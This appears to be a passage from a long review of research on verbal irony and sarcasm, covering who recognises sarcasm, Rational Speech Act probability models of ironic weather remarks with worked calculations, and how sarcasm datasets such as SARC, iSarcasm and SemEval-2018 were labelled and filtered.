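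Age and native language made a significant difference for these tweets, but country did not. Oprea and Magdy's abstract nevertheless lists country among the influential variables. The country comparison covers only Britain and the United States. In an earlier study that they discuss, Indian and American annotators disagreed more with annotators of the other nationality than with those of their own, but nobody had asked the people who wrote that study's tweets what they meant.

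The American men's tweets were harder for everybody. Their peers scored only 0.48, and older British women scored 0.40, the same as a judge who called every tweet sarcastic. Young American women recognised more of the men's sarcasm than other young American men did, so similarity between author and reader is not always an advantage.

When judges could look at the authors' profiles and other tweets, only age among the British women still made a significant difference to the F-score. This is weak evidence that outsiders had lacked information that the context supplied. With 30 sarcastic tweets from each set of authors, a real gap could easily fail to reach significance, and the non-native readers' score for the women's tweets rose only from 0.55 to 0.59. Oprea and Magdy also recorded people's demographics but not what they knew, so we can't tell whether readers over 45 missed references or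 were just quicker to suspect sarcasm in the young.

### Irony among other pragmatic skills

If irony depends so much on knowledge, one might expect people who are good at using knowledge of the world to be good at irony. *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use*, a large study of individual differences with lead authors Sammy Floyd and Olessia Jouravlev, bears on this. It tested 776 people, 376 in the first experiment and 400 in the second. MIT News, in *When it comes to language, context matters*, reported that the study sorted their pragmatic skills into three clusters.

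Each participant spent about eight hours on 20 tasks involving things such as jokes, metaphors, polite lies and tone of voice. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of tasks on which the same people tend to do well or badly. After they controlled for general cognitive ability, one cluster of tasks seemed to involve social conventions, another intonation, and a third causal inferences from knowledge of the world. Irony fell in the social cluster, alongside indirect requests and conversational implicatures, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News's *How the Brain Interprets Sarcasm, Tone, and Hidden Meaning*. A second experiment largely reproduced the three clusters.

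In *The 3 Ways We Read Between the Lines* (2025), Nautilus reports the researchers' point that understanding social conventions, including irony, requires reasoning about other people's mental states and helps people save face. Irony arguably lets a speaker express a negative opinion without imposing it.

Irony may still need knowledge of the world despite this result, because the world-knowledge cluster concerned how physical events cause each other, not facts like those about Ben's repairs or Henman's fans. A fair test question also has to supply the facts its answer depends on, so this kind of study can measure how well people use knowledge but not whether they share it with a particular speaker. The researchers chose the cluster names after seeing which tasks went together, so the names are interpretations.

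Research on autism suggests that the social cluster may contain separate skills. *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context* describes consistent evidence that autistic people understand irony differently from others, although they understand indirect requests. One proposed explanation is that a request such as "Can you…?" follows a familiar pattern that listeners can learn, whereas irony also requires theory of mind.

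### Does the contrast hold?

Irony that rests on a violated expectation and irony that rests on shared knowledge may be the same thing, because a hearer must know an expectation to notice that something violates it. The expectation may be stated in the text, as when a character says what she is hoping for, or it may come from a general norm, such as the wish for good weather, or from two people's shared past. If they are the same, "Lovely weather" and the tap remark work in the same way and differ only in where the hearer finds the expectation.

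A hearer must know an expectation to notice that it was violated, but can understand irony without noticing a violation first, as Candy's husband may do in Utsumi's pizza example. Experiments by Kreuz and Link also cast doubt on the need for specific expectations. Kreuz and Link varied what people expected to happen, what did happen, and whether the speaker's comment was positive or negative. The fit between comment and outcome affected how readers handled the irony, but the prior expectation did not. Readers still need general expectations, because they must know which outcomes people usually welcome.

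The claim about where expectations are kept has better support. It fits Kreuz and Glucksberg's explanation of the difference between positive and negative irony. Norms are also a kind of shared knowledge. Enfield, in *Common ground as a resource for social affiliation*, counts shared expectations as common ground along with mutual knowledge. Every example of irony therefore depends on shared knowledge, and the simple ones use knowledge that almost everybody has.

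However, the conclusion is wrong about the tap. The woman states the expectation outright: Ben says the job will take five minutes. The stranger doesn't know the other half of the clash, which is how long Ben's jobs really take. A hearer needs both halves, and either can be missing.

| Remark | What somebody expected or hoped | What is really the case |
|---|---|---|
| "Lovely weather", in rain | A dry day (general norm) | Rain (in view) |
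| "Terrible weather", in sunshine, after a friend's gloomy forecast | Storms (the friend's earlier words) | Sunshine (in view) |
| "Ben says it's a five-minute job" | A quick repair (in the remark) | Ben is slow (shared past) |
| The tweet about cars and garages | The rich can protect their cars without harming birds (general norm) | Spikes on the trees (news) |

With this correction, the argument does replace the two kinds with a range. At one end, nearly anyone could supply both halves. Further along, a hearer must follow the news or know a country's tennis players, and at the far end only two friends have the knowledge needed.

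The range leaves out whether the knowledge is mutual, which matters for irony. A colleague who has privately noticed Ben's slowness can see that the remark contradicts the facts, but can't be sure it is a joke without knowing that the speaker has noticed too. Katsos and Kissine argue that hearers need the speaker's perspective only sometimes, which supports treating mutual knowledge as a separate matter.

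Irony depends on the speaker's attitude as well as on shared knowledge. Popa-Wyatt cites a case from Grice in which two people walk past a car with a shattered window. One says, "Look, that car has all its windows intact", and the other is baffled. Both can see the window, both know that car windows are normally whole, and the speaker is openly pretending. Grice explains that the remark fails as irony because it expresses no critical or hostile judgement. A hearer who notices the clash between a remark and the facts must still identify the foolishness or disappointment that the speaker is commenting on.

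The original contrast survives only as a practical difference between remarks that a given reader can work out from the words and setting provided and remarks that he can't. An experimenter can move a remark from one group to the other by changing the story. If she adds that Ben's last five-minute job took until Thursday, a stranger can recognize the irony from the text. If she removes that sentence and a reader or a language model still calls the remark ironic, the answer must rest on something else, such as the reputation of the phrase "five-minute job".

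## A probability model that joins expectation and knowledge

A stranger and a colleague who hear someone call Ben's repair a five-minute job start with different expectations. Psychologists have used probabilities to represent such differences in a model where one hearer takes a remark as sincere and another takes the same remark as ironic.

The model belongs to the Rational Speech Act (RSA) framework, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. Their later survey, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, replaces Grice's list of maxims with the single assumption that a speaker chooses words that will help her listener, relative to some topic, without wasting effort.

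### A listener who imagines a speaker

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, illustrate the method with the example of a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker wants a listener to pick out one of them, may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle", and says "blue".

The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, who knows only what the words mean. "Blue" is true of two objects, so he gives each a probability of 0.5. If he had heard "circle" instead, he would be certain which object was meant.

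The speaker chooses a word according to how likely it is to make this literal listener pick the object she means. If she means the blue circle, "circle" is twice as likely to work as "blue", so she says "circle" with probability 0.67 and "blue" with probability 0.33. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally likely to work, so she says each with probability 0.5.

The pragmatic listener infers which object the speaker meant from the word she chose. For each object, he multiplies the probability that she would have said "blue" by his prior, which is how likely he thought that object was before she spoke. She would say "blue" with probability 0.5 for the square and 0.33 for the circle, so with equal priors he gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. He leans towards the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". A strong enough prior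 for the circle would outweigh this inference.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's rule is a product of truth, informativeness and economy, which match three of Grice's maxims. But the truth factor rules out irony. If a sentence is false of some state, the literal listener gives that state a probability of zero, so a speaker who wants to convey that state never uses the sentence, and the pragmatic listener never infers the state from it. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove in *(RSA)²* that this holds for the basic framework in general. When someone in a blizzard says "The weather is amazing", the basic pragmatic listener concludes that she likes blizzards.

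### Uncertainty about the topic

A model can allow for false remarks if the listener is unsure what the speaker is talking about. Suppose someone says she paid "a million dollars" for a coffee. The remark is absurd if her topic is the price, but useful if her topic is how she feels about the price, because a literal listener who believed it would correctly conclude that she is upset. The pragmatic listener knows that coffee never costs a million dollars, so he infers that she is talking about her feelings and that the coffee was expensive, but at a plausible price.

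Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, extended this account from exaggeration to irony. An earlier version recorded only whether the speaker felt bad about something, so it gave a speaker who felt good no reason to choose a negative word. They added a second scale from the psychology of emotion, so that the model represents both valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is). "Terrible" and "amazing" have opposite valence but the same high arousal, so a speaker who mainly wants to show that she feels strongly can use either word.

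The model has four steps. In the formulas, a vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "proportional to": one works out the right-hand side for every option and then divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The literal listener is

L_literal(s, A | u) ∝ P(s) × P(A | s) if u is true of s, and 0 otherwise

Here u is the utterance, s is the state of the weather, and A is the speaker's feeling about it, which has a valence and an arousal. P(s) is the prior probability of that weather, and P(A | s) is the probability that somebody would feel A about it.

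The speaker's utility, which is how well an utterance serves her purpose, is

U(u | s, A, q) = log Σ L_literal(s′, A′ | u), summed over all s′, A′ for which q(s′, A′) = q(s, A)

The topic is q, and q(s, A) is the part of the situation that the topic picks out: the weather itself, the valence or the arousal. The sum is the probability that the literal listener ends up right about the topic. If he is wrong about everything else, the speaker loses nothing. She then chooses her words by

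S(u | s, A, q) ∝ e^(λ × U(u | s, A, q))

where λ sets how strictly she prefers the most useful utterance. When λ is 1, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, and she chooses each utterance in proportion to the chance that it leaves the literal listener right about the topic. Finally, the pragmatic listener is

L_pragmatic(s, A | u) ∝ P(s) × P(A | s) × Σ P(q) × S(u | s, A, q), summed over the topics q

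where P(q) is the probability that the speaker is addressing topic q.

### "Terrible" under a clear sky

The textbook chapter *Inferring the Question-Under-Discussion* uses a smaller version with three states of the weather (terrible, ok and amazing) and three equally likely topics. It can be worked by hand if feelings follow the weather exactly, so that only terrible weather causes a negative feeling and only ok weather leaves people calm. The speaker can say "terrible", "ok" or "amazing". The table gives the probability that she says "terrible" when λ is 1.

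| Weather she has in mind | Topic is the weather | Topic is valence | Topic is arousal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Ok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazing | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The halves appear because "terrible" and "amazing" both tell the literal listener that she feels strongly, so she is equally likely to pick either.

Now suppose that speaker and listener are looking at a clear sky, and the listener's priors are 0.02 for terrible, 0.08 for ok and 0.90 for amazing. She says "terrible". He multiplies each prior by the average in the table:

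- Terrible: 0.02 × 5/6 = 0.017
- Ok: 0.08 × 0 = 0
- Amazing: 0.90 × 1/6 = 0.150

The total is 0.167, so the probability that she thinks the weather is amazing is 0.150 ÷ 0.167 = 0.90. Her words rule out ok weather and raise the probability of terrible weather only from 0.02 to 0.10.

If the listener cannot see outside and gives each state a prior of 1/3, terrible gets 1/3 × 5/6 = 0.278 and amazing gets 1/3 × 1/6 = 0.056. The probability of terrible is then 0.278 ÷ 0.334 = 0.83, so he takes the speaker literally. If he drops arousal from the list of topics, every entry in the bottom row of the table becomes zero, and he reads "terrible" literally with certainty, even when he can see a blue sky.

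The listener will therefore read the remark as ironic only if he knows enough about the weather to think it more than five times as likely to be amazing as terrible, and the speaker has a strong feeling worth conveying. This suggests an answer to Sperber and Wilson's question of why people make ironic remarks at all. The listener can already see the weather, so the speaker makes the remark to convey her reaction to it.

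When the priors are reversed to represent a storm, the model's listener reads "amazing" as terrible with probability 0.85. The model has no built-in preference for positive words, so it doesn't reproduce Kreuz and Glucksberg's finding that "Terrible weather" in sunshine is harder to understand than a positive remark in a storm.

### Nine views from a window

Kao and Goodman estimated their priors from people's responses in their first experiment. They showed 49 American participants nine photographs, three each of sunny weather, cloudy weather, and rain or snow. For each photograph, participants imagined someone, such as Ann, looking out at the view. They chose the word she would use for the weather, from "terrible" to "amazing", and rated how likely she was to feel each of seven emotions, including excitement, contentment and anger. The word choices gave P(s) for each photograph. The ratings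 gave P(A | s), after a statistical method reduced the seven emotions to two main dimensions, which matched valence and arousal and together accounted for 83% of the variation.

In the second experiment, 59 people saw the same photographs. Ann was now looking out with a friend and said "The weather is terrible!", or the same sentence with "bad", "ok", "good" or "amazing". Participants rated how likely the remark was to be ironic, what Ann really thought of the weather, and how she felt. The average irony rating for "terrible" was 0.90 out of 1 under one of the sunny photographs and 0.15 under one of the bad-weather photographs.

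The first of these ratings is surprising if negative irony has to echo a gloomy forecast, because Ann's friend had made none. However, the experimenters asked about irony directly, which probably made participants look for it. People may easily recognise irony when asked about it and still find the remark odd in conversation.

The table shows how closely several versions of the model matched people's answers across the 45 combinations of photograph and adjective, measured by correlation (1 is a perfect match).

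| Model | Weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ignores the words and uses the photograph | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Topics include valence but not arousal | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Topics include valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Estimated ceiling, given noise in the answers | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The full model comes close to the ceiling on weather and reaches it on valence, its clearest success. Without arousal, the model takes "terrible" in sunshine as a sign of displeasure, as expected from the worked case, and does worse on valence than a version that ignores Ann's words.

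However, much of the model's fit comes from the photograph. A model given the photograph but not Ann's words already reaches 0.79 on weather and 0.84 on valence. Kao and Goodman also chose λ and the topic weights (0.3 for weather, 0.3 for valence and 0.4 for arousal) to fit the second experiment, so its results are not a wholly independent test, although these are few adjustments for so many judgements. In a check on whether the model simply falls back on its priors, it still interprets "The weather is ok" as meaning ok when the prior strongly favours amazing weather. The worked case fails this check because it counts ok weather as plainly pleasant.

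The fit shows that the model's conclusions match people's, but not that people reach them in the same way. Goodman and Frank present RSA as describing what a language user works out, and leave open which mental steps produce the answer. Reading times like those in Țurcan and Filik's experiments therefore don't test RSA directly.

### Adding a rhetorical strategy

Listing the feelings that weather might provoke is easy, but doing so for every remark is much harder. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues point out that an ironic speaker may want to express annoyance, be funny, or test whether the hearer is paying attention. Their model, (RSA)², leaves out the speaker's motive and instead represents her rhetorical strategy, such as literal speech, irony or exaggeration.

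Each strategy r has a function f_r(c, m, u), which gives a number from 0 to 1 for how well the utterance u expresses the meaning m in the context c. In a blizzard, the irony function gives "The weather is amazing" a 1 for the meaning terrible and a 0 for the meaning amazing. This function replaces the truth test in the literal listener:

L_literal(m | c, u, r) ∝ f_r(c, m, u) × P(m | c)

The speaker and the pragmatic listener then follow as in basic RSA, once for each strategy. The last step averages over the strategies:

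L_pragmatic(m | c, u) = Σ L_pragmatic(m | c, u, r) × P(r | c, u), summed over the strategies r

P(r | c, u) is the probability that the speaker is using strategy r, given the context and her words.

In a simple version, irony swaps each word for its opposite, and the literal and ironic strategies start out equally likely. A computer-checked analysis, also titled *(RSA)²*, proves that the ironic reading is then more probable exactly when the prior favours the opposite state. With the clear-sky priors, "terrible" means amazing with probability 0.90 ÷ 0.92 = 0.98. With equal priors, the listener gives the literal reading a probability of 0.5, whereas Kao and Goodman's listener gives it 0.83. Dropping the feelings therefore also removes the model's default preference for the literal reading, unless the strategy probabilities restore it.

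On the weather data, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues report an average gap of 0.123 between their model's probabilities and people's, compared with 0.128 for Kao and Goodman's model. This advantage is very small, and (RSA)² used more information, since a small neural network learned the strategy functions from part of the same data and the strategy probabilities came from participants' ratings of how ironic each remark was. The comparison does show that a model can match people's readings without representing feelings, provided it is given an estimate of how likely irony is.

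### A language model supplies the numbers

Most remarks don't come with a survey of 49 people, so Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues asked a language model for the probabilities. They tested the result on PragMega+, a set of short stories that extends an earlier test called PragMega. Each story ends with a remark and offers four interpretations: the literal meaning, the ironic meaning, one that merely shares words with the remark, and one that is irrelevant. They added 25 ironic stories to the original 25, then made a literal version of each of the 50 by changing the facts. In one ironic story, Bruce comes home and tells his children, "I love how clean your room is," when they haven't cleaned it. In the literal version, they have.

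The twins are a useful control because the remark and the answer options stay the same, so a system that ignored the story could give the correct answers an average probability of at most 0.5.

The test used 25 ironic stories and their 25 twins. For plain prompting, the researchers showed the story and the options to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model by current standards, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. For (RSA)², they also asked the model whether the speaker was sincere, and what she would mean in each case. A second model, Llama-8B, wrote 50 other things the speaker might have said, which the speaker step needs for comparison.

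The table gives the average probability of the correct answer. The prior is the model's estimate, made without the remark, of what the speaker would convey. For the last column, the researchers replaced it with equal probabilities for all four answers.

| Method | Without speaker step | With speaker step | With speaker step, no prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| (RSA)², strategies weighted by probability | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
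| (RSA)², likelier strategy only | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

The best version beats plain prompting by 0.12 on average, but it does worse on literal stories. On ironic stories, plain prompting gave the correct answer a probability of 0.48, and every version of (RSA)² gave it more than 0.8. On literal stories, that probability fell from 0.95 with plain prompting to 0.77 with the best version of (RSA)². The drop comes from the question about sincerity, where the model put the probability of insincerity at a reasonable 0.88 for ironic stories but at 0.45 for literal ones. Much of the improvement on ironic stories therefore came from treating more stories as ironic, as the Gemini model did when it labelled almost everything ironic.

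The results also offer little support for the reasoning about speakers that gives RSA its name. The best system doesn't use the speaker step. Where that step did help, the last column suggests that the gain came mostly from the prior. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues attribute the step's weak contribution to the alternative remarks. For a story in which a teacher calls a pupil who failed an entrance test "really sharp", Llama wrote alternatives such as "Her scores were well below average." When there are many plain ways to express the intended meaning, the imagined speaker spreads her choices among them, so her actual remark is weak evidence for that meaning.

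Language models may be able to supply better alternatives. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, used language models within models of three pragmatic tasks, none of which involved irony, and found that they reliably proposed suitable alternatives. The language models were less reliable at judging those alternatives, and did better when asked for intuitive judgements than for theoretical ones.

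The prompts also narrow what (RSA)² can count as irony. They define an insincere speaker as one whose words contradict the context, and tell the model that such a speaker means the opposite. (The researchers avoided the word "irony" because it made the results worse.) A liar would fit this definition as well as an ironist, but the friend who asked about the restaurant's business card would not, because her question has no opposite.

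### Mockery, quiet irony and private history

Kao and Goodman acknowledge that their model does not capture the ideas behind the echoic and pretense theories, and hope to add them later. In their model, the speaker's feeling is only about the weather. If a friend promised sunshine all week and it pours, "Amazing weather" makes fun of the friend's forecast, but the model assigns the remark the same meaning it would have if nobody had made a forecast. Goodman and Frank note that speakers also aim to insult, comfort or flirt, and that modellers can add such aims to the speaker's utility. A model of sarcasm would also need to represent who is being insulted.

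Arousal is also a poor substitute for scorn because it works only when the words are as intense as the feeling. In the worked case, someone who calls a storm "ok" can never mean that it is terrible, since "ok" matches terrible weather on none of the three topics. The full model, with its graded feelings, would give this reading some probability. But much irony is understated, such as the remark about Ben's five-minute job. An estimate of five minutes doesn't convey exasperation, even to a colleague who knows how long the job will take.

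The same feature gives Kao and Goodman's model the right answer in Grice's case of the car with the shattered window. "That car has all its windows intact" conveys no strong feeling, so in the model a speaker has no reason to say it about a car with a broken window, and the listener is baffled, as Grice's was. A version of (RSA)² that only replaces a remark's literal meaning with its opposite would interpret this one as ironic.

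Private history, such as a colleague's memory of Ben's repairs, can enter these models only through the prior. Someone has to supply that prior, but neither strangers answering a survey nor a language model would have access to this history unless the text mentioned Ben's record. Bohn et al. (2022) combined common ground with expectations about informative speech in a single probabilistic model, but they were studying how children learn new words.

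Even with the right prior, the model doesn't treat the listener's knowledge as common ground. The notes to a computer-checked version of the model from Kao and Goodman's *Let's Talk (Ironically) About the Weather* explain that the prior, P(s), cancels out of the literal listener's formula because each adjective is true of only one state. The imagined speaker's choices therefore don't depend on what she thinks her listener knows about the weather. The model gives the same interpretation for a listener who found out about a storm in secret as for one standing in it beside the speaker.

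This matters most when the speaker might be lying. Suppose Carla, in sunny Denver, has already seen a report of the blizzard when Don calls to say that the weather is lovely. Don may be joking, or he may be hiding the danger so that she doesn't order him off the road. In the model, a speaker always wants the listener to be right about something, so the model can't represent Don as trying to deceive Carla and would classify his remark as ironic in both cases.

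## How sarcasm is labelled and what the labels leave out

Suppose the woman with the dripping tap posts "Ben says it's a five-minute job" online. A researcher collecting sarcastic posts can check whether she added a tag such as "#sarcasm", ask strangers to judge the post, or ask her what she meant. The strangers will probably call it sincere because they don't know Ben, but she will say she was joking. A detector that calls the post sarcastic will then match her label but not theirs. Any score for detecting sarcasm therefore depends on who supplied the labels, what readers saw besides the words, and whether the dataset's makers removed posts that a stranger could not work out.

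### Labels from tags

Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, collected comments from Reddit, where users often end a sarcastic comment with "/s". Their corpus, SARC, holds 533 million comments from 2009 to 2017, about 1.3 million of them tagged. They kept only commenters who had already used the tag, because others might be sarcastic without knowing the convention. They also left out all replies to sarcastic comments, since people often join in a joke without marking it.

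"A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm", which introduced SARC, reports a manual check of 500 comments tagged as sarcastic and 500 untagged ones, each read with the surrounding conversation. About 1% of the tagged comments were mistakes, and 2% of the untagged ones were clearly sarcastic. Because tagged comments make up just 0.25% of the corpus, this implies about eight untagged sarcastic comments for every tagged one. The estimate is based on only ten comments, and the true ratio could be half that or nearly double. Either way, most of the sarcasm in the corpus is labelled "not sarcastic". The mislabelling matters less in SARC's balanced test, which pairs one tagged reply with one untagged reply to the same comment, because few of the untagged replies are sarcastic.

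Authors who know the convention still leave the tag off when they think their sarcasm is obvious. *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) points out that SARC's sarcastic comments are therefore essentially those their authors considered ambiguous enough to tag. Researchers have to delete the tag before testing a detector, so they test it on remarks whose authors doubted that the words alone would convey the sarcasm.

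Friends can recognise sarcasm from what they both know, and strangers may use a tag instead. In a sample from July 2014, Khodak and colleagues found that 0.927% of Reddit authors marked their sarcasm, compared with 0.002% of authors on Twitter. They suggest that Reddit users need the tag more because they are largely anonymous and share no context. Users of the two sites also have different habits, so this explanation remains a guess.

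Five people took the balanced test on 100 pairs of replies, with the full conversation in view. On average they picked the tagged reply 81.6% of the time, and their majority vote was right 92.0% of the time. Because people struggle with sarcasm about obscure hobbies, the researchers built a second test from Reddit's politics forum, a subject all five knew well. On that test, the average was 83.0% and the majority vote was right 85.0% of the time. Khodak and colleagues think voting helped more on mixed topics because the group pooled its knowledge. That is plausible, but with 100 pairs in each test, the gap between 92% and 85% could be due to chance. The individual averages barely differ, so knowing the subject seems to have helped little.

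### Labels from authors and from observers

Another problem with Twitter hashtags is that people also use them to talk about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!" *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) examined an older dataset whose makers had removed the hashtags and asked people to label the tweets. Of 831 tweets that had carried a sarcasm tag, the labellers called 486 (58%) not sarcastic. Either the writers had meant something else by the tag or the labellers had missed the sarcasm, and nobody had asked the writers which.

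Oprea and Magdy built the iSarcasm dataset by asking Twitter users to label their own tweets, using the same survey method as in their study of British and American writers. The users also explained their sarcastic tweets and reworded them to say the same thing plainly. The dataset has 4,484 tweets, of which 777 are sarcastic. None of the sarcastic tweets contains a sarcasm hashtag, so a collection built from hashtags would have missed them all.

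Three observers of the same gender and country then labelled each tweet in the test portion. The table compares their majority verdict with the authors' own labels.

| | Observers said sarcastic | Observers said not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The observers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were sincere, giving them an F-score of 0.616. The best of seven detection systems scored only 0.364, and calling every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.32.

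The tweeters' own explanations show why a stranger would miss the sarcasm in some of these tweets. One tweet thanks a writer for being "so entertaining" at a book signing, where the writer had in fact berated the tweeter in front of the audience. Another says that a man who "made 5 grand" will be all right for a while, but he had cashed out early on a bet that would have won him 295,000. By contrast, anyone who knows that tailgating is bad driving can understand the tweet that asks a company whether its drivers take a course in it. Author labels keep all three kinds of tweet in the dataset, so a low score on iSarcasm partly reflects facts that no reader had.

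Author labels have limits too. People chose which tweets to submit, and a linguist discarded sarcastic tweets whose explanations seemed unclear or unjustified. The survey collected 1,236 sarcastic tweets and 3,708 ordinary ones. The finished dataset leaves out 459 of the sarcastic tweets and one ordinary one, so the linguist probably removed most of the missing tweets. Some of them may have been sarcasm that the linguist didn't understand.

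Observers also differ in what they know. Loakman, Maladry and Lin (2023), in *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot*, give the example of someone saying they have just learned that a thing can be "80% halal". A reader who knows that food is normally either halal or not will recognise the irony, but a reader who doesn't may take the remark literally. Loakman and colleagues argue that researchers should report who their human judges were, and found that studies of computer-generated humour and irony seldom do.

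### Why speakers and observers disagree

The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus contains 7,036 replies to short everyday situations. Speakers rated from 1 to 6 how sarcastic their reply was and how annoyed they felt, and four to six observers rated the same two things.

Jang and Frassinelli (2025) used the corpus to study failed sarcasm in *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*. In one situation, a friend, Steve, asks about the speaker's plans for a date, and the speaker answers, "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig." The speaker rated this 6 for sarcasm and the observers rated it 1. In another, Steve has spent half a year in Japan and brings up Japanese customs whenever the two eat together. The speaker says, "That's cool to hear!" The observers rated this 6 for both sarcasm and annoyance, while the speaker rated it 1 for both.

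Observers agreed with speakers more often when the speaker's sarcasm and annoyance were both high or both low. In those cases, observers who judged the annoyance correctly judged the sarcasm more accurately. When the speaker's sarcasm and annoyance didn't match, judging the annoyance correctly didn't help. Annoyance seems to be a useful clue to mockery, but the speaker with the date was barely annoyed.

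Jang and Frassinelli then compared language models with both sets of labels. BERT and RoBERTa, two classifiers trained on the corpus, agreed better with observers. Where annoyance matched sarcasm, BERT's F-score was 0.77 against observers' labels and 0.72 against speakers'. Four small general-purpose models, which received only a prompt, agreed better with speakers. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, scored 0.59 against observers and 0.64 against speakers. The speakers' advantage disappeared where annoyance and sarcasm didn't match.

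Jang and Frassinelli suggest that general models take the speaker's point of view by default. When the researchers told two of the models to judge as an outside observer, the scores did not improve, and the models kept describing the speaker's feelings.

The advantage may have a simpler explanation. It appears only among replies for which high sarcasm and high annoyance go together by definition, so a model could match the speakers' labels there by guessing whether the situation was annoying, without working out what the reply meant. However, the models do not seem to treat annoyance as the answer. When the researchers also told them how annoyed each speaker was, which is enough to infer the speaker's label for these replies, one model's F-score rose by 0.12, but the others gained 0.05 or less. It remains unclear why the models lean towards the speakers' labels, and the evidence comes from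 one corpus and from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

Jang and Frassinelli also propose that general models are more sensitive than trained classifiers to disagreement among observers. All the models did worse on replies that divided the observers. As evidence, they cite the general models' scores, which fell from 0.71 to 0.53 against observers' labels and from 0.70 to 0.58 against speakers' labels. But the trained classifiers' scores fell from 0.80 to 0.57 and from 0.76 to 0.61. Their fall was also larger against observers' labels, by at least as wide a margin, so these figures do not show that the general models are more sensitive.

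### Clashes inside and outside the text

Labels of either kind record whether a remark is sarcastic but not what a reader needs to know to recognize the sarcasm. Ghosh, Musi and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Verbal Irony*, use a distinction from earlier work that comes closer to this. Irony typically sets positive words against a negative situation. The incongruity is explicit if the message contains both, as in "Pictures of you holding dead animal carcasses are so flattering", and implicit if the reader has to supply one of them. For example, "Driving in Detroit is fun ;)" is ironic only to someone who already thinks that driving there is unpleasant.

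The researchers found 1,000 ironic tweets through hashtags and checked them by hand. Two annotators then judged 38.7% of them explicit and 61.3% implicit. This is similar to separating irony that a stranger can work out from irony that a stranger can't, but it depends only on what the author wrote down. "Lovely weather", posted without any mention of rain, and the remark about Ben are both implicit, though far more readers can work out the first.

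Ghosh and colleagues asked five people to reword each tweet so that it stated what the author meant. A program then sorted the rewordings by how they changed the tweet.

| How hearers reworded the tweet | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite word ("flattering" becomes "gross") | 48.5% | 34.8% |
| Negation ("not flattering") | 24.9% | 32.3% |
| Opposite or negation, with the feeling toned down | 14.3% | 17.6% |
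| Question turned into a statement | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Opposite phrase, or an inference from the situation | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| "I wish…" | 1.3% | 1.9% |

"Not flattering" is weaker than "gross". Hearers seem to choose a stronger criticism when the bad situation is stated, and to hedge when they must imagine it. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that Grice's account suits explicit irony better, while Sperber and Wilson's suits implicit irony. The table supports this only slightly, because opposite words and plain negations, which both reverse the literal meaning as Grice's account requires, together make up 67% of the rewordings even for implicit tweets. The instructions also included a dictionary definition of irony that mentions "the opposite", which may have encouraged people to reverse the words.

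In the same study, markers of irony, such as emoticons, appeared in 21% of the implicit tweets and 10% of the explicit ones. Writers appear to add a signal when the text states only one side of the clash, much as Reddit users may add "/s" for readers who don't know them.

### Three types of irony in a competition

A 2018 competition came nearer to scoring kinds of irony separately. For *SemEval-2018 Task 3*, Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste (2018) gathered 3,000 tweets through the hashtags #irony, #sarcasm and #not, and had three linguistics students sort them into types. They added other tweets by the same users to balance the ironic ones. Teams built systems to identify each tweet's type from its text, without the hashtags. The table shows the best F-score among the 31 teams for each type.

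| Type | Example | Tweets in the corpus | Best F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal irony with a polarity contrast | "I love waking up with migraines" | 1,728 | 0.697 |
| Situational irony | "Most of us didn't focus in the #ADHD lecture." | 401 | 0.460 |
| Other verbal irony | "Yeah keeping cricket clean, that's what he wants" | 267 | 0.233 |
| Not ironic | | 2,396 | 0.843 |

A polarity contrast reverses a positive or negative judgement. The migraine tweet fits the expectation account well because it mentions migraines, which nearly everybody expects to be unpleasant.

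In theory, situational irony fits the expectation account even better, but the lecture tweet and the story of the rescuer who saves an enemy only report ironic events.

Only some of the irony in the remaining category depends on background knowledge. To understand the cricket tweet, a reader must know who "he" is and what he has done, but the joke that human brains disappear every day and that some "have never even appeared" needs no special knowledge. The low score of 0.233 therefore doesn't measure how hard knowledge-dependent irony is. The category is also the rarest, which gives systems the fewest examples to learn from and tends to lower the F-score.

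### What filtering removes

The competition's organisers also removed ambiguous tweets from the test set, meaning those whose irony a reader could see only with extra context. These tweets would have tested outside knowledge. Removing them cut the test set from 958 tweets to 784 and the ironic share from half to 40%. The organisers must therefore have removed about 165 ironic tweets, roughly a third of those in the original test set, and hardly any others.

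Other tweets stayed in the corpus with labels that were wrong from their writers' point of view. Van Hee and colleagues labelled a tweet as not ironic if it lacked the context to be sure. One of their examples reads "Is Obamacare Slowing Health Care Spending?", followed by "#NOT". Its writer apparently meant the question scornfully, but a system that knew enough about American politics to recognise this would be marked wrong for calling the tweet ironic.

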